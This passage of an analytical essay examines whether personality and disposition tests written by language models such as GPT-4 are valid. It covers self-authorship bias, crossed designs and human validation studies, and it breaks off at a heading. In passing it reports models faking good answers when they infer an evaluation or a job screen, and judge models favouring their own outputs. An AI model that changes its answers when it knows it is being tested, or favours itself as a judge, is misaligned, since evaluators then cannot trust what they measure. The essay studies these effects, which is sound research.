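These figures come from eight models: GPT-3.5, two versions of Mistral-7B, two of Tulu 2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and OLMo 7B. To their credit, Lee and colleagues did not rely on GPT-4's own answers for their main evidence of validity. If GPT-4 had reversed most of its labels when writing the test, the other models' answers would probably have revealed the error.

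Some of these eight models, however, are related to GPT-4 or to each other. GPT-3.5 comes from the same developer as GPT-4. The two Mistral models share a base model, and so do the two Tulu models, one of which is the other after a further stage of training. Tulu's developers trained it on instructions called Tulu2Mix and then on preference data called UltraFeedback. Lee and colleagues sort the texts in both sets by personality trait but do not trace who wrote them. To the extent that GPT-4 wrote or graded those texts, the Tulu models learned from its output and may share its mistakes about the traits.

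Lee and colleagues also report how four models, including GPT-4, scored when acting high or low in each trait. The last column averages these scores across all eight traits, after subtracting the scores for acting low from 100, so a model that always picked the option its persona called for would get 100.

| Model | Agreeableness, acting high / low | Psychopathy, acting high / low | Average over all traits |
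|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.8 / 0.1 | 72.3 / 0.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.0 / 7.2 | 98.9 / 11.7 | 88.3 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 86.6 / 11.2 | 76.2 / 2.1 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 83.9 / 35.3 | 72.2 / 22.0 | 73.3 |

Mistral's agreeableness scores of about 87 and 11 are close to the 88 and 12 that a respondent would get if it played its persona perfectly but 12% of the keys were wrong. A respondent that made mistakes on 12% of items under a correct key would also score 88 and 12. A list of the items on which Mistral, GPT-3.5 and Llama all departed from the key would help to decide between these explanations, because errors in the key should affect all three models on the same items, while the models' own mistakes should be scattered across different ones. Lee and colleagues report averages by trait, which don't show where the models departed from the key.

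### Two raters, a classifier and no human respondents

The strongest evidence for the key is that two people's judgments matched it 97.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For a sample of 200 items, they read an option together with its situation and judged whether it represented the high or the low level of the trait. Lee and colleagues call them psychological professionals in the main text, and an appendix describes them as graduate students with undergraduate training in psychology.

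These raters did not learn the traits from GPT-4, so their agreement makes a badly mistaken key unlikely. If the 200 items were a simple random sample and every miss was a fault in the key, roughly 1% to 6% of the full set, or about 90 to 460 items, would be miskeyed, far below the 20% in the invented example. But the raters judged only the text of the options. Their agreement doesn't establish that agreeable respondents choose the option keyed as agreeable, or that the choice depends only on agreeableness.

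The items in Lee and colleagues' appendix show why the difference matters. In one extraversion item, the user has an invitation to a fashionable show and a crucial project deadline the next day. The two high-extraversion options recommend going. The low-extraversion options recommend staying home to work, or dropping by briefly and then working. GPT-4 recommended staying home. Any rater can see which answers are more extraverted, but a respondent could easily choose between them out of concern for the deadline, which reflects conscientiousness.

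A further check used T-EVALUATOR, a classifier that Lee and colleagues made by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on TRAIT. It labels a text with a trait and a high or low level. They tested it on the IPIP-NEO, a human personality questionnaire that was not used to build TRAIT. On the 120-item version, it got the level right for 94.2% of the statements and the trait right for 65.0%. GPT-4, given ten examples, scored 98.3% for level and 60.0% for trait. GPT-4's high and low labels in the TRAIT key therefore carry over to statements written by people, which supports the content of the items, though the evidence for the trait labels is much weaker.

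Lee and colleagues then used T-EVALUATOR to relate a model's scores to its training data. Training on Tulu2Mix moved the scores of Llama 2 7B, and for seven of the eight traits the direction matched the balance of high and low texts in the data. For openness, 41% of the texts were classified as low and 10% as high, but the model's score fell by only 8.2 points. This is a good approach because it looks for a cause of the scores. But T-EVALUATOR was trained on the same GPT-4 labels that define the test, so an error in how GPT-4 labels a trait would affect both the test scores and the classification of the training data.

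No people took TRAIT as respondents. In the paper and its appendices, people appear only as raters and as the subjects of older studies, so there is no evidence that agreeable people choose the options GPT-4 labelled agreeable, or that people's scores on TRAIT agree with their scores on the BFI. The validation of the BFI does not carry over to TRAIT, because GPT-4 turned the BFI's short statements into descriptions and then into scenes, and respondents choose among pieces of advice instead of rating statements.

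Language models did take both kinds of test. Lee and colleagues found that for various traits and models, scores on the self-report tests matched neither one another nor the scores on TRAIT. They see this as a weakness of self-report, which may well be right given how often models refused to answer or changed their answers. Still, the mismatch is a failure of convergent validity, and either kind of test could be at fault.

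### GPT-4's scores, its authorship and its ability

Without a persona, GPT-4 chose a high option on 86% of the agreeableness items and 93% of the conscientiousness items. It scored 35 on extraversion and 11 or lower on each Dark Triad trait. These results are for a model from early 2024 and don't describe current models.

The plain agreeableness score gives no obvious sign of a self-authorship effect. Claude 3, from a different company, scored 87. An effect is still possible, because no one knows what GPT-4 or Claude 3 would have scored on an equally good test written by someone else.

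In the persona exercise GPT-4 did lead, with an average of 95.2 against 88.3 for GPT-3.5. An authorship advantage would produce this lead, and so would greater ability, since GPT-4 was also the most capable of the four models. To see why the data cannot separate the two, suppose that the persona score $F_i$ of model $i$ depends on its general ability $C_i$ and on whether it wrote the test:

$$F_i = c + \beta C_i + \delta S_i + e_i$$

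$S_i$ is 1 for the author and 0 for every other model, $\delta$ is the advantage of being the author, and $e_i$ is everything else peculiar to the model. Only GPT-4 has $S_i = 1$, so fitting the equation means drawing a line through the other three models, extending it to GPT-4's level of ability and taking the remaining gap as $\delta$. But that gap also contains GPT-4's $e_i$ and any bend in the line beyond the range of the weaker models, and adding more items would not separate them. Claude, a model of similar ability that did not write the test, would have been the natural comparison, but the persona exercise did not include it.

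Greater ability could explain GPT-4's lead of 6.9 points over GPT-3.5. Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise with two sizes of Llama 2, neither of which wrote any of TRAIT. On the scale in the table, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 73.3 and the 13-billion-parameter model scores 79.7. That difference of 6.4 points is about as large as GPT-4's lead.

Any advantage GPT-4 gained from writing the answer options did not ensure that it would take on an assigned personality. When told to be highly psychopathic, it averaged 72.3, far below GPT-3.5's 98.9. GPT-4 scored 37.3, 80.0 or 99.7, depending on which of three persona prompts it received. The items and the key were the same each time, so the low average reflects a failure to take on the persona under some wordings. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training is the reason.

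Ability also correlates with the scores that models get without a persona. In the published version of the paper, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) compare trait scores with results on standard ability benchmarks across a handful of models. Agreeableness correlates 0.95 with the average benchmark score, and Machiavellianism −0.95. They present this as predictive power, like that of personality for outcomes in people's lives. It could equally mean that more capable models are better at finding the answer that a well-behaved assistant would give. The sample also mixes finished assistants with raw models that had no training in how to behave, and the finished assistants tend to do better on both the benchmarks and the trait test.

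### Options that are easy to see through

An item is transparent when a respondent can tell which answer goes with which end of the trait. The two raters' 97.5% accuracy supports the scoring key, but it also means that TRAIT is very transparent. Transparency is most harmful when one end of the trait looks better than the other. In one agreeableness item, someone named Areah is anxious at a support group and asks the user to hold their hands. The high options are to take Areah's hands gently or with a reassuring smile, and the low options are to suggest breathing techniques or a stress ball. GPT-4 chose to take Areah's hands, but a respondent who merely wants to give the kind answer will also score as agreeable.

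An option's wording can also reveal whether it is high or low on the trait. In all five extraversion items that Lee and colleagues print with GPT-4's answers, at least one low option begins with "Consider", and no high option does. In four of the five, a high option begins with "Definitely". Assistants tend to phrase things cautiously, so one might score low on extraversion because it picks the options with cautious wording. Five items out of 8,000, all from one description, can't show that the fault is general. Researchers could test whether the wording affects scores by rewriting the options so that cautious and enthusiastic wording occur equally often at both levels.

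According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), a study of bias in model-generated personas, Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that older models from several families gave more socially desirable answers to Big Five questionnaires once they could infer that they were being evaluated. Those were self-report questionnaires, and scenarios might have been less prone to this problem.

*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) gave TRAIT's Dark Triad items to seven newer models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3, and varied only the introduction. The neutral introduction promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Others presented the test as part of the selection for a job at a psychological treatment centre, or for a leadership post that involved decisions harmful to employees.

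Most models lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores for the treatment centre and raised them for the leadership post, without being told how to answer. When Popa and colleagues explicitly asked for a ruthless profile, most models' scores on these two traits rose by more than 70 percentage points. Unusually, GPT-4.1 left many items unanswered under some of the explicit instructions, probably because of its safety mechanisms.

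These shifts show that the models can identify the "dark" options and choose or avoid them depending on the introduction. A low psychopathy score under a neutral introduction therefore describes what a model does under that introduction. To count as a trait, the behavior would have to persist when the incentive changes, and for Machiavellianism and narcissism it mostly didn't. The shifts do not prove that TRAIT measures nothing, since people can fake personality tests too.

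A general distinction between good and bad answers may also explain why models' scores on the Dark Triad traits are so highly correlated. In the human studies that Lee and colleagues cite, Machiavellianism correlates 0.25 with narcissism and −0.47 with agreeableness. In models acting out personas, the correlations were 0.97 and −0.86. TRAIT therefore hardly distinguishes Machiavellianism from narcissism for these respondents, which is poor discriminant validity. Lee and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the persona prompts, and a prompt that asks for one of these traits may also produce the others.

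Psychologists address transparent items by making respondents choose between answers that look equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) applies this method to questionnaire statements. It rates how desirable each statement would be for an adult on a nine-point scale, then builds 30 pairs of statements about different traits with ratings as close as possible. TRAIT's options could be matched in the same way, although it is hard to write unfriendly advice that looks as good as friendly advice.

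### TRAIT in later research

Researchers still use TRAIT, and many treat its validity as settled. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) cites the 97.5% figure as validating the dataset's quality. Popa and colleagues call TRAIT a validated framework, and *FATE-5* (2026), a study of how to control a model's Big Five traits, describes TRAIT's questions as psychometrically grounded. That last description is true of the 71 statements from which the questions were developed. *FATE-5* also notes that scores vary with wording and response format, and it recommends using several instruments.

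*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* is more critical. Its doubts about whether models' scores mean what human scores mean extend to TRAIT. Later users can also overlook the limits of the scores' stability. Popa and colleagues used a single wording for each condition because, they write, TRAIT had shown limited sensitivity to paraphrase. In the original figures, however, changing the instructions altered 28.1% of answers to the Dark Triad items, and rewording the items altered 16.8%. Shifts of 70 points are much too large to result from wording, but some of the smaller ones might.

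Some projects also use GPT models to score answers to TRAIT. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which compares ways of giving a model a personality, had models answer TRAIT's scenarios in their own words and used GPT-4o to rate the answers. In some of the runs meant to raise extraversion, nearly every answer got 5 out of 5. Free answers remove the clues in GPT-4's options, but the scorer now comes from the same model family as the test's author, and ratings that are all at the maximum can't distinguish between respondents.

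*Profile-LLM* (2025) searches for persona prompts that move a model's score on TRAIT's 5,000 Big Five items as far as possible in the desired direction. A prompt found this way will favour whatever options GPT-4 labelled as extraverted or agreeable, including any it labelled wrongly. A high TRAIT score for such a prompt is therefore no better evidence that the answer key is correct than GPT-4's own score was, even if the model answering has no connection with GPT-4.

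## Experiments that compare a model on its own items and on items by others

TRAIT had only one author, so its data could not separate the effect of authorship from that of ability. Researchers can separate the two by having several models each write a test, giving every test to every model, and checking whether models do unusually well on their own. Two groups ran such experiments in 2025, both mainly with tests of ability. Their results show that writing a test can raise a model's score on it, but applying these results to personality takes some inference.

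### Mathematics and language questions

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write benchmarks in mathematics and in language understanding. All seven then took every benchmark. Because some benchmarks are harder than others, Yuan and colleagues divided a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same questions. With $R$ for this relative score, the self-bias of a model $M$ is

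$$B(M) = R(M,\ \text{own benchmark}) - R(M,\ \text{human benchmark})$$

For example, a model that scores 75% on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 60%, has a relative score of 1.25. If it scores 69% on a human-annotated benchmark, where the average is again 60%, its relative score there is 1.15 and its self-bias is 0.10. The seven models' mean self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

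A statistical check indicated that two of the models had probably seen the human mathematics benchmark in training, and that four had probably seen the human benchmark for language understanding. Having seen the answers raises the second term in the formula for a model, which makes its self-bias look too small. It also raises the reference average, which makes self-bias look too large for the other models.

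Yuan and colleagues then looked for the causes by letting each model supply only one part of a benchmark.

| Source of bias | What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The key to human-written questions | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Question domain | The questions, which another model reworded and labelled | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Language style | A rewording of human-written questions | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |

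Wrong labels account for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects, which is about 0.14 in mathematics and 0.07 in language understanding. Both sums exceed the total self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured, so the effects evidently overlap, and the percentages show the effects' order of importance more reliably than their exact sizes.

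OpenAI's o3-mini did the annotation in the question-domain experiment because annotating everything by hand was impractical. Two of the seven author models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also OpenAI models. If o3-mini shares some of their mistakes, the estimate for question domain includes part of the effect of wrong labels. The estimate for wrong labels is more reliable because the questions and correct answers in that experiment came from existing human benchmarks.

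### Translation

In translation a model can write the test, judge the answers, or do both. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied these roles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages for which models have relatively little training data: Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations. Xu and colleagues turned the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and defined the bias of model $i$ as

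$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\theta_{i,j}$$

Here $\theta_{i,j}$ is the average rank of model $i$ on the test by model $j$, and $n$ is the number of models. A negative value means the model ranks better on its own test than on the other models' tests.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
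| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on both of the other tests, so its self-bias is the largest, at $1.123 - 1.673 = -0.550$. The formula treats the other two models' ranking as correct, so if Gemini and GPT-4.1 both undervalue Claude's translations, that error counts as Claude's self-bias.

Xu and colleagues replaced the judge with MetricX-QE, a separate program for scoring translations, to isolate the effect of writing. They also replaced the texts with human-written ones to isolate the effect of judging.

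| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judged the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Did both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and judging compound. All three models showed more bias when they did both than when they only wrote, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less than when they only judged. Xu and colleagues caution that the judging experiment used different texts, which makes the middle row hard to compare with the others. Writing alone is the closest equivalent to choosing situations for a personality test. Setting a scoring key is closer to judging, because the author decides in advance how much each answer is worth.

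Part of the advantage came from repetitive writing. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases over and over, and Gemini was better than the other models at turning this broken text into sensible English. Xu and colleagues used the separate scoring program to compare each model's 50 most varied texts with its 50 least varied. The bias was weaker on the varied texts for all three models. For GPT-4.1, for example, it shrank from −0.296 to −0.195.

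The models also wrote easier texts when they had to provide a translation at the same time. The average translation error score on Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73. A model seems to avoid questions it can't answer well when it has to write the answers too.

Self-bias was weaker in languages with plenty of training data. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no model's bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. In a second task, the models wrote and judged open-ended questions for chatbots. Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias in English, but GPT-4.1's was −0.205, close to its −0.218 in Bemba. On Chinese-to-English translation, the models gave one another nearly perfect scores, which left little room for bias to appear.

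Most personality tests for models are in English, so broken text should rarely be a problem. But a bias would be easier to see in personality scores than in translation, where near-perfect marks hide it, because personality scores have no perfect value for good models to converge on.

### Applying the results to personality items

None of the models in these experiments answered personality items, so these parallels are inferences. Wrong labels correspond to errors in the scoring key, question domain to the choice of situations, and language style to the wording of situations and options. Labels were the largest source of bias in the ability tests, which is a reason to examine the scoring key first. But personality items have no correct answers, and nobody knows whether the three sources of bias rank in the same order for them.

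The choice of situations seems to vary between authors when a test concerns attitudes or dispositions. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's tool for having a model write scenarios that test other models, and compares the scenarios that different models wrote to detect political bias. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models. If two models wrote tests of extraversion, one might similarly set most of its scenes at parties and the other in meetings. A respondent who is outgoing only at parties would score high on the first test and low on the second, even if every item's scoring key were correct.

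Writing the key and the options together may also narrow the range of situations. By analogy with Gemini's easier Bemba texts, GPT-4 may have tended to choose situations for TRAIT in which a clearly high and a clearly low response were easy to write, rather than ambiguous ones in which people's traits might make more difference.

In an ability test, a model's wrong labels tend to raise its own score, because it looks for the correct answer both when it writes the key and when it takes the test. In a personality test taken without a persona prompt, the model decides which response is agreeable when it writes the key, but decides what to do or advise when it takes the test. Suppose again that the author counts blunt criticism as agreeable in 20 of 100 items. The faulty key adds 20 points to its agreeableness score if it usually recommends blunt criticism, and subtracts 20 if it usually recommends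 tact.

The direction of the bias may also depend on the trait. A model trained as an assistant may choose whichever option it considers most acceptable, and it can recognise that option most easily in items it wrote. Authorship would then raise its agreeableness score and lower its psychopathy score. Averaging the effect over all traits could give a figure near zero even though each trait score was strongly biased, so studies should report the size and sign of the effect for each trait.

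### The crossed design

To measure a self-authorship effect, a researcher can have several models write tests of the same trait, to the same specification, and give every test to every model. The table shows invented scores for three models.

| Respondent | A's test | B's test | C's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Model B | 78 | 77 | 74 |
| Model C | 78 | 74 | 74 |

Model A scores 10 points higher on its own test than on the others. Some of that gap could arise because A's test gives high scores to everyone. B and C can show how much, since they score 78 on A's test and 74 on each other's, a difference of 4 points. A's self-authorship effect is therefore

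$$(90 - 80) - (78 - 74) = 6$$

The calculation assumes that a score is a sum of separate parts. Write $x_{ij}$ for the score of respondent $i$ on the test by author $j$:

$$x_{ij} = m + r_i + t_j + s_i\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

In this equation, $m$ is the general level of the scores, $r_i$ is how high the respondent tends to score on any test, and $t_j$ is how high respondents tend to score on this test. The self-authorship effect $s_i$ applies only when the respondent is also the author, and $e_{ij}$ is error. In the first bracket, $r_A$ cancels because A is the respondent on both sides of the subtraction, which leaves $s_A$ plus the difference in $t_j$ between A's test and the others. The second bracket contains only that difference, so subtracting it leaves $s_A$ and some error.

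Model C has a self-authorship effect of 0. It scores 74 on its own test and averages 76 on the other two, but A and B also average 2 points lower on C's test (77) than on each other's (79). The same calculation gives an effect of 3 for B. The calculation uses no human-written benchmark, so it avoids the problem that Yuan and colleagues had with models that had seen the human questions.

Xu and colleagues' formula includes only the first of the two subtractions. Including the second, using the ranks in their table, changes the bias from −0.26 to −0.16 for Gemini, from −0.29 to −0.43 for GPT-4.1, and only slightly for Claude, from −0.55 to −0.51. These corrected figures are rough because a model that moves up in rank on its own test may push another model down, so scores suit the design better than ranks.

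Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied judging with a crossed design in which eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 job candidates and nine of those models scored all 5,500 letters on a ten-point scale. When the CV accompanied the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored its own letters 0.14 points above its average for the same candidates. The nine judges together favoured those letters by 0.12 points, so most of that preference was not particular to Gemini. DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured its own letters by 0.22 points, while the judges as a group favoured them by 0.10, so more of its preference was its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own letters.

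Related models can distort the comparison. When the judges saw only the cover letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked its own letters 2.1 places above the midpoint and those by the related Gemini 3 Flash 1.9 places above it. A personality study that included both models and counted Gemini 3 Flash among the "other" authors might therefore underestimate the self-authorship effect. Grouping authors by company and, where known, by shared training data is safer.

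Small tests are too noisy for this purpose. If each test in the invented example had 100 items worth one point each and the errors were independent, the standard error of A's 6-point effect would be about 6 points, so the effect would be indistinguishable from chance. With 1,000 items per test, the standard error would be about 2 points, and a 6-point effect would be about three standard errors from zero.

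### Errors that all authors share

A crossed design detects only differences between an author and the other models. Suppose A, B and C all put the same 20 wrong keys about blunt criticism in their tests. When told to act as an agreeable person, each scores 100 on all three tests, so the self-authorship effect is $(100 - 100) - (100 - 100) = 0$. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a self-authorship effect of zero does not show that the keys are right.

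Adding a fourth model might not help, because it could share the mistake. A test written by psychologists and validated with people would be more useful, as would having a group of people take all the tests. If the three models scored 100 on their own tests but 80 on the psychologists' test, or if agreeable people scored 80 on the models' tests, the researcher would have reason to examine the keys.

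The same limitation applies to tests that pool items by several models, which Yuan and colleagues propose as a remedy for self-bias. In their method, the models that write the items share their lists of topics and reword one another's questions. Each model also rechecks its labels after receiving the other models' answers. The researchers then combine the benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose scores correlate most closely with the combined scores. The table shows the average results for mathematics.

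| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One author | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| One author, after sharing topics, rewording and checking labels | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| Several authors, equal weights | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| Several authors, adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Pooling items from several authors accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias. When seven models write equally weighted shares of a test, each has an advantage on only the seventh it wrote, and the other six have similar advantages on their own shares. In a separate comparison with adjusted weights, self-bias fell from 0.030 with three authors to 0.005 with seven. A model that wrote none of the items may still be at a small disadvantage against all seven.

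The procedure removed nearly all the self-bias but improved the labels only slightly. o3-mini, which again stood in for human judges, rated 87.7% of labels correct before the procedure and 89.2% afterwards. In a personality test, weighting by agreement would also favour whichever idea of a trait is most common among models, even on items on which people disagree.

### Anthropic's model-written questions of 2022

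Researchers at Anthropic were using language models to write tests of dispositions well before TRAIT. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) includes a set of about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on risks from advanced AI, in 16 categories such as a desire for power or for wealth. The questions are structured like personality items, in that the key marks an answer as a sign of the disposition and no answer is correct.

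According to *Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a 2024 audit of this set, people wrote about a third of the questions. An early internal version of Claude wrote the rest, working from examples by Anthropic's researchers. A separate query to a language model determined which answer indicated the disposition, and crowd workers spot-checked the results.

People and a model each wrote questions for every category, so the auditors could compare the two sets. In the power-seeking category, Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all categories, the average gap between the two sets was 23 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Haiku comes from the same company as the model that wrote the questions, but two respondents are too few to attribute its larger gap to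 shared origins. Neither respondent wrote the questions, so the comparison measures how much a test's author affects other models' answers, not how a model responds to its own questions.

The two sets also differed in topic and format, which have little to do with either author's idea of power-seeking. The human-written questions had a consistent format and sometimes more than two options, while the model-written ones used varied headings and always had two options. The auditors had a newer model write questions and steered it towards the topics in the human set, which reduced the gap to 2 or 3 points.

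They also found that some of the model-written options contained hints about the key, including one marked "PICK THIS", and that the answer keys for the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories were inverted throughout. If the 88% came from an inverted key, the correct figure would be 12%, which is 13 points below the figure for the human-written questions. Even the author model's own answers under a persona prompt could have exposed the inverted keys.

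The human-written questions were not clearly better. The auditors had GPT-4o mini rate every question's quality on a ten-point scale, because it came from a different company than the model that wrote the questions. The model-written questions averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. A model's ratings are weak evidence that model-written questions are good, especially since some of the model-written questions had inverted keys. But the auditors also found faults in the human-written questions when they read them, so a test isn't a reliable standard for comparison just because a human wrote it.

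### Bloom and Petri

Developers now use models to write whole conversations for testing other models. Bloom, one such tool, works in four stages. A model first analyses the description of a behaviour, such as flattery, and then invents scenarios that might bring it out. Next, it carries out each scenario with the model under test, playing the user and any software tools. Finally, a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. Each stage can use a different model.

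In the benchmarks released with Bloom, Claude Opus 4.1 did all four jobs for 16 tested models. In a further study of how much models favour themselves when they are meant to be neutral judges, Opus 4.1 was both the evaluator and one of the four Claude models tested. The ranking of the four changed with how much the evaluator reasoned, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased. Without runs in which another company's model wrote and judged the scenarios, readers can't tell how much Opus 4.1's role as evaluator affected its own result.

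The choice of model for the third stage can change the results even when the scenarios stay the same. Gupta and colleagues instructed some models to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation and compared them with ordinary models. The two groups' average scores differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 conducted the conversations and by about 6 points when other models did. A low score for a behaviour may therefore reflect how the scenario unfolded rather than the model under test.

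Bloom's main validity check resembles a persona check. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to display each of ten behaviours, and Bloom distinguished the instructed models from ordinary ones for nine of them. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. But the instruction was the same description that Bloom used to write the scenarios, so a mistake in it would have affected both the scenarios and the instructed model's behaviour in the same way.

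Human scores provide more independent evidence about the judge. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Opus 4.1's scores were closest to the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judging instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably gave both an advantage. The human scores support the scoring of finished transcripts, but they don't establish whether the scenarios represent the behaviour well.

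Petri, another Anthropic tool, tests a model's behaviour more broadly, starting from short written instructions for each scenario. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each used 181 such instructions to hold conversations with every tested model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then separately scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per tested model. The roles of judge and tested model still overlap, because Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also tested.

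Anthropic averaged the scores over both scenario writers and all three judges, which dilutes any favouritism towards one company's models but does not measure it. The individual scores would allow something close to a crossed analysis. For example, using the same judge throughout, a researcher could check whether Claude models score better when Claude Sonnet 4.5 conducts the scenario than when GPT-5.1 does, and whether OpenAI's models show the opposite pattern.

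## Scenario tests written by GPT models and answered by people

People do not share GPT-4's weights, so their answers to a test it wrote can contradict the scoring key in a way that the model's own answers cannot. If the key treats blunt criticism as kindness, agreeable people will tend to lose points on those items, and the items will correlate negatively with the rest of the test. No one has checked TRAIT against people's answers in this way, but psychologists have done so for several scenario tests that GPT models wrote for people.

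### Eleven items on gregariousness

In *Creating a Psychological Test in a Few Seconds* (2024), Krumm, Thiel and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, could write an SJT of gregariousness, the facet of extraversion that concerns enjoying company. The study had 419 participants.

The researchers analyzed the answers with confirmatory factor analysis, which involves specifying which items depend on which trait and then checking how well that model reproduces the correlations between items. The fit is poor when many of these correlations differ from the predicted values, often because some items share something besides the trait, such as a setting.

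The statistical model fitted the full set of eleven items poorly but a reduced set of eight acceptably. Li and colleagues report that the GPT-3.5 test had an omega of 0.82 and correlated 0.64 with self-reported gregariousness. Omega is a reliability coefficient like alpha, but it allows some items to depend on the trait more strongly than others. A human-written situational judgment test of the same facet had an omega of 0.68 and a correlation of 0.69.

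Krumm and colleagues judged the two tests to be similar. However, the GPT-3.5 items correlated more strongly with one another than the human-written items did, but slightly less with the self-reports. Dividing each test's correlation with the self-reports by the square root of omega estimates what the correlation would be if the SJT had no random error, which gives 0.71 for the GPT-3.5 test and 0.84 for the human-written one. A larger share of what the GPT-3.5 items had in common may therefore have been something other than gregariousness, although one study of one facet is weak evidence for this.

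Li and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 also made mistakes in the scoring key. It sometimes wrote fewer high-trait options than the prompt specified, or labelled an option high-trait when its content did not fit that label.

### Choosing items after seeing the answers

Krumm and colleagues chose the eight items in their test after seeing how people answered all eleven. There are 165 ways to choose eight items from eleven, and some will fit better than others by chance. The acceptable fit therefore needs to be confirmed with a new group of people.

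The correlation of 0.64 is much less likely to be a result of item selection. If all eleven items had a true correlation of zero with gregariousness, and the researchers had kept the eight that happened to correlate best with it among 419 people, the total score would have correlated with it at only about 0.06.

Selection does far more damage when the pool is large. Li and colleagues mention an earlier project in which Götz and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 1,000 items, of which only 20 met their standards. Imagine a pool of that size in which every item is worthless and unrelated to the others. In a sample of 400 people, the 20 items that correlate best with the trait will each do so at about 0.12, purely by luck. Adding them up compounds the luck:

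$$r_{\text{total}} = \frac{20 \times 0.12}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.54$$

A correlation of 0.54 would seem good enough to publish, but it would drop to about zero in a new sample. Researchers can avoid reporting such an inflated correlation by choosing items using one group's answers and reporting results from another group.

Given this selection, eight good items out of eleven show that GPT-3.5 can draft items that researchers can use to build a test based on people's answers. The result is not evidence that thousands of items never tried on people are also good.

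### Forty items without editing

Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using every item they generated. GPT-4 wrote eight items in Chinese for each of the five facets in Mussel and colleagues' German test, and the researchers did not edit any. Participants answered these 40 items, along with 40 statements for the same facets from the NEO-PI-R, an established Big Five questionnaire. The 443 valid respondents had an average age of 28, and 97.5% had at least a bachelor's degree. Two weeks later, 80 people took the GPT-4 test again.

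| Facet | Alpha, GPT-4 test | Alpha, NEO-PI-R | Two-week retest, GPT-4 test | Correlation between the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Gregariousness | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Openness to ideas | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Self-discipline | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The correlations between matching facets average 0.53, which is good for unedited first drafts. Every item correlated positively with the score for its own facet, with values from 0.17 to 0.67. An item with a reversed key would normally correlate negatively, so GPT-4 does not seem to have reversed any. This supports the key more strongly than TRAIT's two raters could, because it is based on respondents' choices rather than on how the options read.

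The five-facet structure also fit the data fairly well. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model reproduces the data than one in which all items are unrelated. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually look for at least 0.95. The CFI was 0.95 for GPT-4's test and 0.94 for the NEO-PI-R. However, the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations was larger for GPT-4's test, at 0.11 compared with 0.06 for the NEO-PI-R.

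The openness to ideas scale has an alpha of 0.70, which suggests it is usable, but people's rank order on it changed considerably within two weeks, faster than a trait should change. With only 80 people, the true retest figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

### The compliance facet

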